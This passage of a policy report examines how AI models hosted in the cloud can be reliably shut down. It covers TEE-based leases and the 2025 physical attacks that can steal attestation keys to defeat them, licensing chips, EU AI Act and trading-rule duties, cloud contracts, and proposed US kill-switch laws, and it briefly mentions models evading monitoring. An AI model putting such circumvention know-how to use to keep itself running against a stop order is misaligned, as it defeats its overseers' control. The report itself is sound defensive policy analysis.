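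The key service can control how many copies run under lease. Trach and colleagues suggest using leases to limit how many protected programs run at once. If the triage service normally needs 20 machines, a request for a 21st lease would be a reason to ask the host why it needs another.

### Attacks by the owner of the hardware

Everything above assumes that the TEE works, but its makers promise this only if nobody physically attacks the hardware. Asad and colleagues point out that AMD treats the company that operates the hypervisor as untrusted and the company that houses the machine as trusted, although in current clouds these are usually the same company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep overhead very low.

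In 2025, researchers showed that such attacks are cheap. The equipment for two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, costs $50 to $1,000 (Keysight, 2025). Intel says both used its third-generation Xeon server processors. A third attack, TEE.fail, affects newer servers and needs equipment costing less than $1,000, according to Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The attack also affects AMD's SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and could use such keys to run AI workloads without the protection Nvidia's GPUs provide. It also reports no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

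Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of their protection. Intel said it wouldn't issue an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for the first two attacks, and advised users to understand how well a platform's owner guards it. It also said a memory integrity feature in its newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations for TEE.fail. For a different physical attack, however, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* repeats that the problem is out of scope but lists fixes from December 2025.

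The worst outcome for a lease would be the theft of an attestation key. The host could use it to sign a false report that it was running the approved program. The key service would accept the report and send the decryption key, and the host could then decrypt the weights and run them anywhere. The host would need to succeed only once, because refusing later renewals would not stop it from using the decrypted weights.

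Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects the vendors' reply that physical access is outside their threat model, saying "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Asad and colleagues take the opposite view, that the attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access. The objection is right for a shutdown that has to work against the host's wishes, because the adversary owns the hardware and the vendors make no promise about that case. The vendors did state this limit in advance, so a customer worried about hackers or a careless cloud administrator still gets what they promised.

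Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. Asad and colleagues report that researchers chained firmware flaws on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips to extract the secret behind the attestation keys. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* concerns a report that a malicious hypervisor could undermine protection against memory tampering. Nvidia's system is proprietary and hard to inspect, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, so outsiders will probably take longer to find its flaws.

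Sakurai writes that a real fix for the 2025 memory attacks requires changing the encryption engine inside the processor, and that as of 2026 it isn't realistic to wait for that change.

The lease is still worth having at the hospital. Without it, the host can keep the triage model running by ignoring an email. To defeat the lease, the host would probably have to send staff to attach equipment to a server and then hide the fraud from its customers. Few cloud companies would take that risk for the income from one triage service. A host is more likely to take it if the weights belong to one of the most capable models and the host answers to a hostile government, because $1,000 is then a trivial sum. A developer in that position shouldn't deliver the weights, even encrypted, unless somebody it trusts also guards the machines.

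### Chips that enforce a licence

Some researchers want to build the permission check into the chip. Under *offline licensing*, an AI chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which would cover a set time or amount of computation. Its owner could load a new licence by hand, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG) would place a secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The secure processor would check the chip's work against rules that authorised parties could update.

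Such a chip could block any model from running without permission, including a stolen copy or one with open weights. A lease on encrypted weights can't do that. But the chip would have no access to the radiologists' reports, so the hospital would still need its monitor to detect when the miss rate had reached 3%.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rated the readiness of many such measures in mid-2025. Their lowest rating is for measures that have no working prototype and are still missing definitions of important parts. They gave it to limits enforced by chips, location tracking in chips, and checks that new chips contain the required mechanism. They gave their highest rating to controls on whole data centres, among which they include kill switches for chips. Prototypes of licensing chips may have appeared since, but the memory attacks published later in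 2025 suggest that the remaining work is harder than it looked, because a licensing chip must resist an owner who can take it apart.

Existing chips would also remain in use. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had a licence mechanism and the old ones stayed in service, about a tenth of all computing power would still be unlicensed by then. A limit on training the largest models might still work, but a rule for stopping a triage model wouldn't, because the model could run on a handful of old chips.

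Every buyer would have to pay for the extra hardware and put up with any loss of speed, including the many who would never run a dangerous model. According to Sakurai, an earlier Intel TEE for consumer computers resisted this kind of memory attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

Abuse of power is a more serious objection. Whoever issues the licences could shut down the AI services of a rival company or another country's hospitals for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2026 the US government stopped two models and left the rest of the cloud running, but an authority that licenses chips could stop everything that runs on them. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they list would greatly expand government authority over AI development, but reply that controls imposed after dangerous systems are in use would have to be much more invasive and might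 not work. That argument has some force for systems that could cause a catastrophe, but very little for systems used for hospital triage.

A licensing authority and the triage model's key service would also be single points of failure. If thieves stole the authority's signing key, they could issue permissions to anyone. If the authority went bankrupt or lost its connection, every service that depended on it would stop. *Self-Expiring Data Capsule using Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) proposes encrypted data that becomes permanently unreadable when a condition is met, without any action by its owner or an outside service. That would remove the need for the key service, but the developer would have to deliver a new copy of the model after every false trip.

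Dividing the authority would probably work better, as in plants that require two out of three shutdown channels to agree. The hospitals, the developer and an independent assessor could each run a key service, and a lease would need approval from any two. One dishonest operator could then neither keep the model running nor stop it alone. To avoid common causes of failure, as plants must, the three services would need to run different software on different clouds.

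## How a technical standard becomes a duty on a developer or host

A SIL 2 target or a lease protects patients only if companies adopt it, and the standards are voluntary. The foreword to IEC publications says they "have the form of recommendations for international use". IEC leaves certification to independent bodies and accepts no liability for injuries caused by relying on its documents. IEC 61508 uses the word "shall" throughout, but a company has to comply only when something outside the standard makes it binding.

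### Four routes from recommendation to duty

The most direct route is a law that cites the standard. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus, defines a small or medium-sized enterprise by pointing to a Commission recommendation from 2003. That recommendation had no legal force, but some of a company's duties under the AI Act now depend on it. In the same way, a legislature could require triage services to have a shutdown function that meets SIL 2 of IEC 61508. It would have to choose between naming the 2010 edition, which would stay binding after the third edition appears, and referring to whichever edition is current, which would let a standards committee change people's legal duties.

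EU product law more often uses a *harmonised standard*. The legislature sets a goal, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company may prove compliance in another way, but this can cost more. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, for all the AI Act's technical requirements.

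A contract is the most flexible way to make a standard binding. The hospital could write SIL 2, monthly tests and the 3% limit into its purchase agreement, and sue if the developer didn't meet them. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the developer's promise wouldn't bind the host.

Finally, a court may use a standard to decide what *reasonable care* required. Suppose a patient sues because a missed scan delayed treatment. A published standard is evidence of what a careful company would have done, but the court doesn't have to follow it. Following common practice may not protect the company either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies didn't supply them. A developer could similarly lose even if no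 competitor had an automatic shutdown. The developer would reply that IEC 61508 grew out of industrial control and that hardly anyone applies it to hospital worklists. That is a fair point, but it would no longer hold once a few hospitals began applying the standard. A court can use a standard this way only after somebody has been harmed.

### What the EU AI Act requires of the triage service

The AI Act places its duties mainly on the deployer and the *provider*, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The triage service's provider is its developer. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that sell in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, so it would cover an American developer with a hospital customer in Frankfurt. The Act has no separate category for a company that only rents out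 machines.

The relevant duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI software that is itself a medical device and needs an outside assessment before sale. The triage model probably fits this description.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Start date for the triage service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | A way for people to stop the system safely | 2 August 2028 |
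| 15 | Developer | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 August 2028 |
| 20 | Developer | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall of a system that breaks the rules | 2 August 2028 |
| 25 | Developer and its suppliers | A written agreement on information, access and help | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Hospital | Monitoring, and suspension of use if the system may present a risk | 2 August 2028 |
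| 72 | Developer | Collection and analysis of performance data for as long as the system is in use | 2 August 2026 in principle |

None of these articles sets a failure probability or requires a shutdown without a human decision.

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to describing a shutdown. The people who oversee the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The developer can build this in, or specify a measure for the hospital to implement. A switch that makes the worklist ignore the scores would probably be enough. The developer could therefore comply even if neither it nor the hospital could stop the model in the cloud.

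The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, where engineers would expect numbers, and tasks the Commission with encouraging others to develop benchmarks. The developer may, but need not, use backup and fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the related rule for general-purpose models. One gap matters especially for a shutdown function. The cybersecurity duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system, so it does not cover an authorised engineer at the developer who raises the limit from 3% to 5%.

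Article 15 requires the developer to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the developer declares a miss rate of 1% and the hospital measures 3%, the developer has good reason to think something is wrong. Article 20 then applies. It requires a provider with reason to consider its system non-compliant to immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate" (as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 20 AI Act*). A developer could argue that a repair within two weeks was appropriate and leave the service running until then. The article makes no exception for a developer whose model runs in an account that only the host can access.

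Such a developer needs the host's help, and Article 25 may let the developer demand it. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies services or components used in that system must agree in writing on the technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply fully. If the developer can't disable the model without a stop command, the agreement should include one. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, but it is less clear whether the rule covers the host. The host could argue that general computing capacity isn't a service "used or integrated in" the triage system. The new fines also apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention suppliers, so the developer might be the only one fined for a missing agreement. A host that also sells the triage system has a weaker defence because it may count as a distributor,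 and distributors have their own duty to act when a system breaks the rules.

Article 26 contains the duty that best fits the 3% rule. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may endanger patients, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It can suspend use in its own worklist without asking anyone. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, so a developer could write instructions that require the hospital to stop using the scores when the miss rate reaches 3% and to install software that does this automatically. The hospital would then have a legal duty to run an automatic shutdown, though the Act never mentions one. A developer has little commercial reason to write such an instruction, but an assessor could ask for it.

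Article 72 requires the developer to monitor performance throughout the system's life. The developer of the triage service would need the radiologists' reports to do this, and the article provides for deployers to supply some of the data. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The template is optional, so it will not force anyone to measure the miss rate, but a good one could turn the hospital's five choices about its trigger into standard practice.

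### When the duties begin

The original AI Act would have applied its high-risk rules to most listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. According to the European Union, the standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The Omnibus therefore moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a service that sorts scans in an emergency department might have to comply eight months earlier than one that sorts routine scans.

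The delay doesn't cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter and has formally required developers to monitor their high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. But the delayed chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect before 2028.

Even then, the Act won't apply to every triage service. A system already on the market before the start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If one unit was on the market by then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A developer that signed up one hospital network in July 2028 could presumably add the other 20 later and keep the exemption. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a monthly update counts as a significant change, and a developer that wanted to stay exempt would have a reason to call every update minor. Systems intended for public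 authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. The Act may then cover the systems used in many European hospitals, depending on whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

The AI Act's duties may also be limited for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people at least as well as the Act, and it can limit the overlapping duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The hospital's duty to suspend use is not in those articles. Until 2028 the hospital can't cite a legal text that requires a stop function, but EU medical device law already covers the triage service and obliges manufacturers to monitor their products and to correct, withdraw or recall those that don't comply.

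### General-purpose models and machines

If the triage model were built on a general-purpose model, the Commission would have powers over the underlying model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask that model's developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Like the US export directive in June, they depend on officials reaching a decision. The request goes to the developer, which would again have to ask the host to stop the model if the host held the only controllable copy.

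The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models. When the same company builds both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the AI Office supervises the system too. It can order corrective action and charge up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. Medical devices are excluded, so national authorities would supervise the triage service. According to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, authorities' powers to withdraw high-risk AI are new and may be hard to use when the AI runs outside the EU but does harm inside it.

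The EU's Machinery Regulation, whose rules against corrupted software gave the hospital a design guide, becomes binding in January 2027. It applies to manufacturers that sell machines, or safety components for machines, in the EU. Safety components can include software, but the triage service is neither a machine nor a safety component, so the regulation doesn't cover it. If a hospital pharmacy used a robot arm controlled by a model in the cloud, however, the arm's manufacturer would have to ensure that nothing prevented the arm from stopping, regardless of who owned the computers running the model. The regulation can require this because the manufacturer controls the design of the arm, including its motor and power supply, much as the hospital controls the worklist.

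The Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including the stop function and post-market monitoring. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to obtain the presumption of conformity. A single European standard on AI shutdown could therefore have legal weight under both laws, so its drafting matters more than its voluntary status suggests.

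### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Financial law already requires something close to a performance trigger. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that let software place orders on exchanges. A firm must have a *kill functionality*, a manual emergency measure that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. Under a separate rule, the firm must count how often a trading strategy has run, and after a number of repetitions that it sets in advance, the system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

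Several of the rules have a close equivalent at the hospital:

| Rule for the trading firm | Equivalent for the triage service |
|---|---|
| Cancel all open orders immediately | Remove all scores from the worklist |
| Disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated person restarts it | Stop the scores at a 3% miss rate, until a designated person restarts them |
| Shut down without causing disorderly trading | Re-sort the waiting scans by arrival time |
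| Have someone who doesn't report to the trader monitor the trading | Have someone outside the department that uses the scores monitor the misses |
| Record who made and who approved each material software change | Record who changed the limit and who agreed |
| Test the shutdown arrangements every year | Run regular drills |

The trading rules also specify details that the AI Act leaves open. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm must regularly check that it can reach the responsible staff outside trading hours. The rules also include the kind of bypass procedure the hospital needs. A firm may override its controls to send a blocked order, but only temporarily, in exceptional circumstances, and for a specific trade, with a check by the risk department and approval by a named person.

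The regulation still doesn't specify how many repetitions are too many or how reliably the automatic stop must work. A firm could choose a limit so high that its system never reached it, though it would have to defend that choice to its supervisor. The yearly test is also far less frequent than the monthly or daily tests the hospital's software chain needs.

Trading is easier to regulate than triage in one respect, because a firm knows at once how many orders it has sent, while the hospital waits weeks for enough confirmed diagnoses. The trading precedent therefore supports a legal duty to have an automatic trigger, but it is less helpful for deciding what a medical trigger should measure.

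The rules are most useful on outsourcing. A firm that buys or outsources its trading software or hardware remains "fully responsible" for its obligations, according to the European Commission, and must know enough about the product to meet them. It may use a supplier's test environment but is still fully responsible for the tests. A firm that lets clients trade through its own connection is also responsible for their trading and must first judge whether they are trustworthy. A cloud host that sells access to a model is in a somewhat similar position, because it owns the connection and can cut it.

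### How DORA reaches cloud suppliers

Banks run much of their software on rented machines, so the EU added a law on their suppliers, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Like the trading rules, DORA leaves the financial firm fully responsible for its own compliance. It also prescribes what the firm's contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Contracts for important functions must set measurable service levels, give the firm and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and provide for an exit with enough time to move elsewhere.

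A small bank negotiating alone would have little chance of getting these terms from a large host. DORA helps because every bank in the EU has to ask for them, and a host that refuses loses all of those customers.

DORA also puts the most critical suppliers under direct supervision. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors included the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft in their first list of these suppliers. An overseer can inspect these companies and make recommendations, but it can't order a host to follow them. The host has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. If the risk remains, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend their use of the service.

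DORA's method is more useful for a shutdown rule than its content. It is meant to keep services running, so its clauses guarantee that a bank's software stays available, which is almost the opposite of guaranteeing that a model will stop. Health regulators could still use the method by requiring every hospital contract for high-risk AI to include a tested stop command with a deadline, and by forbidding hospitals to buy from a developer whose host won't accept one.

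### Whether a developer can be bound to what it does not control

Developers could object that a shutdown duty makes no sense for a model on someone else's machines. The argument would run as follows:

1. A duty to stop a model is fair only if the company that owes it can stop the model.
2. When a host runs the model as a managed service, only the host can stop that copy.
3. The developer can ask the host to act but can't force it to.
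4. The developer therefore can't guarantee a shutdown.
5. So the law should not require one from the developer.

The factual claims are often true. On Bedrock, for example, the developer can't enter the account where its model runs. EU lawmakers also accept that control matters. The Omnibus bans the sale of AI systems that readily produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. If users get around those safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The EU gives open-source releases as an example, and discusses misuse reporting for providers that keep effective control through a platform or web interface.

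The claim about fairness is the weakest part of the argument, because the law often holds one party responsible for another's work. Lawyers call this a *non-delegable duty*. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence, even if it had chosen the contractor carefully. The authority did not control the lifeguard at the time, but it had taken on the care of a child who had no say in who taught the lesson.

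That reasoning fits the hospital better than the developer. Patients put themselves in the hospital's care and don't choose its software suppliers, and most have never heard of the developer. A court might hold the hospital responsible for a shutdown that failed in the cloud, but it would need a stronger reason to hold the developer responsible too. A clear statute such as the trading regulation is a safer basis for a developer's duty than a judge's extension of the case law.

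A non-delegable duty determines which company pays if a model keeps running, and so gives that company a reason to arrange a reliable way to stop it beforehand, though the duty doesn't itself stop the model.

The developer can't force the host to act during a failure, but before delivering the weights it could have insisted on a stop command, used a lease or run the service itself on rented machines. If it did none of these, it gave up control voluntarily. The law can avoid demanding the impossible by attaching the duty to that earlier decision. A developer could then use any host it likes, provided that the arrangement includes a stop that works.

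Contracts can pass the same shutdown requirement from the hospital to the developer, from the developer to the host, and from the host to any company that runs its data centre. But each link in this chain adds another chance that a shutdown request goes unanswered. If the monitor sends its signed stop message directly to the host, the contracts only have to forbid the parties from interfering with that connection.

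The developer's last option is not to deploy on a host that refuses. This is realistic for a company whose models the large hosts want to sell, but much less so for a small medical software company whose customers all use the same cloud. If each developer asks separately, the host can turn them all down, and the hospitals lose a useful service. A legal requirement that applies to all of them, as DORA does for banks, gives the host more reason to agree.

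The no-control argument is strongest for weights that the developer has already published or that have been stolen. The developer has no contract with the people who run those copies and cannot stop them. A law could still regulate the decision to publish, but that would be a different kind of rule from a shutdown duty and would burden research and competition much more. The argument also applies to some extent to a developer of general-purpose models that never intended its model for hospitals. Under the Omnibus, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes the provider and takes over the duties. The original developer must help with documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should use its system that way. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore be enough to remove its duty to help.

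### What published terms promise

These replies depend on terms that hosts and developers will sign, and standard terms mostly protect the supplier. A clause in Anthropic's terms for Claude, quoted by Mondaq, lets Anthropic suspend a customer's access if the law prohibits the service or would make it materially more expensive to provide. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. According to Mondaq's article, technology contracts usually work this way, and customers have little chance of changing the terms for cheap or off-the-shelf services. They may do better in a large outsourcing deal.

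A shutdown needs a promise in the other direction:

| Subject | What standard terms tend to give | What the 3% rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The supplier may suspend the service for its own listed reasons | The host must block the model within four hours of a valid stop message |
| Audit | Reports from auditors that the supplier has hired | Access to the stop log, and regular drills on the real service |
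| Liability | None for a suspension, and a low limit for other failures | Payment that makes ignoring a stop message more expensive than obeying it |

The first line of that table is easier to change than it looks, because suppliers already reserve the right to suspend service and have built the means to do so, as AWS showed when it blocked Claude Fable 5 in June. The developer is only asking the host to promise to use those means.

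Audit terms are harder to negotiate, because a large host can't let thousands of customers inspect its buildings. An outside auditor's annual report may show that the host manages permissions well in general, but not that the stop command for the triage model works. A drill tests that command without requiring the host to let anyone in. A developer that can get only one concession on auditing should ask for drills.

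Liability limits are the most serious obstacle. AWS's standard agreement has long capped its liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. If a developer pays a host with similar terms $200,000 a year, it could recover at most $200,000, even if the host ignored a stop message and this harmed several patients and led to claims for millions. The developer would have to pay the rest or insure against it. The host would lose so little money by ignoring the message that its main reason to keep its promise to stop would be to protect its reputation.

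The suspension clause that Mondaq quotes makes automatic shutdown easier for the developer to accept, because it removes the fear of being sued over an unnecessary shutdown, but it leaves the hospital to bear the whole cost of one. A fair contract would excuse the developer for any shutdown that followed the agreed trigger and hold it liable for any that didn't, such as a withdrawal for commercial reasons. It would also have to specify who pays for extra radiologists while the service is off, since scans will keep arriving regardless of which company was at fault.

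## Proposed shutdown laws for frontier AI and their reach over cloud hosts

A legislature could require every cloud host to stop a model on request, whereas a single developer can rarely get a large cloud company to promise this. Since 2024, American lawmakers and officials have proposed several shutdown laws for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. None of the five in the table is in force.

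| Proposal | Who is bound | What must be stoppable | Who decides to stop | Testing or reliability | Is the host reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Developers, and operators of large computing clusters | Training, and every copy the developer controls | The developer, on conditions it writes itself | Yearly outside audit | Yes, by a separate duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House, 2026) | Large companies that run a model and sell access to it | The model's outputs, users' access and the model itself | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Voluntary standards only | Probably, if the host sells access itself |
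| Frontier Act (US House, 2026) | AI developers | A company's AI development | The Secretary of Commerce | Audits and outside assessments | Apparently not |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (announced 2026) | Apparently nobody | Nothing specific | Nobody | Federal guidelines on AI agents | Only by guidelines |
| California's report (November 2026) | Large developers | Training, AI agents and access to the model | The developer first, then the state | Regular independent tests | Through the developer |

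SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act would both apply only to models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would cover the triage service only if its developer had built it on such a model. Neither text sets a failure probability or requires an automatic trigger.

### SB 1047 and the copies a developer controls

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

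A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and stopping the model and all its derivatives, but only those copies "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A full shutdown would therefore have included a triage product built on a covered model if the model's developer controlled the product.

The bill did not define control. A developer clearly controls a model it runs itself on rented machines, and clearly doesn't control other people's copies of a model whose weights it has published. A managed service such as Amazon Bedrock is harder to classify. The developer can't enter the account where the model runs, so it could have argued that its duty didn't cover that copy. California's attorney general could have replied that a contractual right to withdraw the model is a form of control. If the developer's argument had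 succeeded, a company could have reduced its legal duty by choosing a host that gave it no command to stop the model.

SB 1047 partly made up for this by also requiring anyone who operated a *computing cluster* to be able to promptly shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or operate models under the customer's control. The host could then have stopped a model without the developer's help. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of networked machines that can train AI and perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full speed, the smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the bill used to define a covered model.

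This second duty applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a model takes far less, so the duty would not have covered a company that rented 20 machines for hospital triage. It was also written for customers who control the model. On a managed service, the host operates the model and the hospital only sends it scans. The copy on Bedrock could therefore have fallen outside both duties.

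The penalties for hosts were small. A cluster operator could have owed at most $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million for a group of related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training. For a model above the main threshold, that maximum would have been more than $10 million.

The developer would also have chosen its own conditions for shutting the model down. It would have had to describe them in detail in a document, publish that document with only limited redactions, and pay an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. It could have met the first requirement with either a measured limit, like the hospital's 3%, or a paragraph about serious emergencies.

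An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes Newsom's veto message, in which he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The triage model is small and can harm people, although medical device law already covers it. The objection is weaker against a shutdown duty than against a complete system of AI regulation, since a rule for large models doesn't stop a legislature from writing another for small ones.

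In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents. It places no duties on hosts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research organisation Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered computing providers and auditors.

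### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules that require each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop *inference*, which means stopping the model from producing outputs
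- end users' access to the model
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut down the model.

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary could still leave these measures out of the rules, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists some of them as things companies would have to be able to do.

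A company that broke the rules could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. A company with $500 million a year in revenue from its models earns about $1.4 million a day, so the larger penalty would quickly ruin it. For a company with $50 billion a year in revenue, the same penalty is about 15% of daily revenue. It could afford to disobey for a few days, though it would also face a federal lawsuit.

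### Whether the Act covers a cloud host

A *covered entity* has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It operates a covered AI system, or a system that incorporates one.
2. It makes the AI system available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the AI system in the previous calendar year.

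None of the conditions requires the company to have developed the model. Elsewhere the bill refers to "the developer or operator" of a system, so its drafters distinguished the two and chose operation as the test. A host that runs a managed service such as Bedrock meets the first two conditions, because it operates the model and sells access. Whether a host meets the revenue condition depends on its sales and on whether the $500 million applies to each model or to all of them together, which the bill does not make clear.

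The host's lawyers would probably focus on a different phrase, the duty to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity". A company becomes a covered entity by operating a model, so the model "of" that company is most naturally the one it operates, even if it runs the model for another developer. If "of" instead means that the company built or owns the model, a host would have to be able to stop its own models but not those it runs for other developers. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) supports this narrower reading, because it describes the bill as a requirement on developers, but the broader reading fits the text better.

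A company that only rents out machines is in a stronger position, because it operates the computers while its customer operates the model and offers it to others. The table applies both bills to the four hosting arrangements, assuming the model is large enough to be covered.

| Who runs the model | Who had to be able to stop it under SB 1047 | Who must be able to stop it under the AI Kill Switch Act |
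|---|---|---|
| Developer, on rented machines | The developer, and the host if the developer rented enough computing power | The developer, if its revenue is high enough |
| Host, as a managed service | The developer if it "controls" the copy; possibly nobody | Probably the host, if its revenue is high enough |
| Customer, with licensed weights | The host of a very large customer; otherwise nobody | The customer, if it sells access and its revenue is high enough |
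| Anyone, with open weights | The host of a very large user; otherwise nobody | Any company that sells access and has high enough revenue |

The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer about managed services than SB 1047 was, but weaker on rented machines. It also does not cover a developer that sells its weights to hosts and runs no service itself, no matter how capable the model is.

A developer that offers a model through both its own service and Amazon Bedrock might have to be able to stop both copies of the model. It has no command that would stop the Bedrock copy, so it would need to get one from AWS or show that AWS's own shutdown duty was enough. This requirement would give the developer a much stronger argument in contract negotiations than it has now.

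The bill provides for yearly updates to both definitions, so the Secretary could settle most of these questions by rule. The Secretary must consider, among other factors, how companies make the weights available. A sentence in the rules could include or exclude hosts that run other developers' models.

### A capability with no reliability target

The bill requires a company to "maintain" a shutdown capability but sets no standard for how well it must work. A manual command that only one engineer knows how to run could satisfy the requirement. A company could also comply if the same team ran the service, the monitoring and the stop command under one cloud account.

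The bill also doesn't count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of its discovery. Like a bypass forgotten for a month, a defect that lasts 30 days raises the year's probability of failure on demand to about 0.08, which is 16 times the hospital's allowance. The 30 days start when someone discovers the defect, so a company that never tests its stop command could have a broken one for years without violating the law.

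Incident reporting has a similar problem. A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Several kinds of covered incident involve a model that evades monitoring, but the bill doesn't require companies to monitor their models, and a company that doesn't is less likely to discover these incidents.

Within 180 days, the Secretary must publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. That is 90 days after the deadline for the binding rules, so companies might have to build the shutdown capability before they have any official guidance on how. The standards could still be useful, because if they recommended monthly drills or a safety integrity level (SIL), a court could later treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

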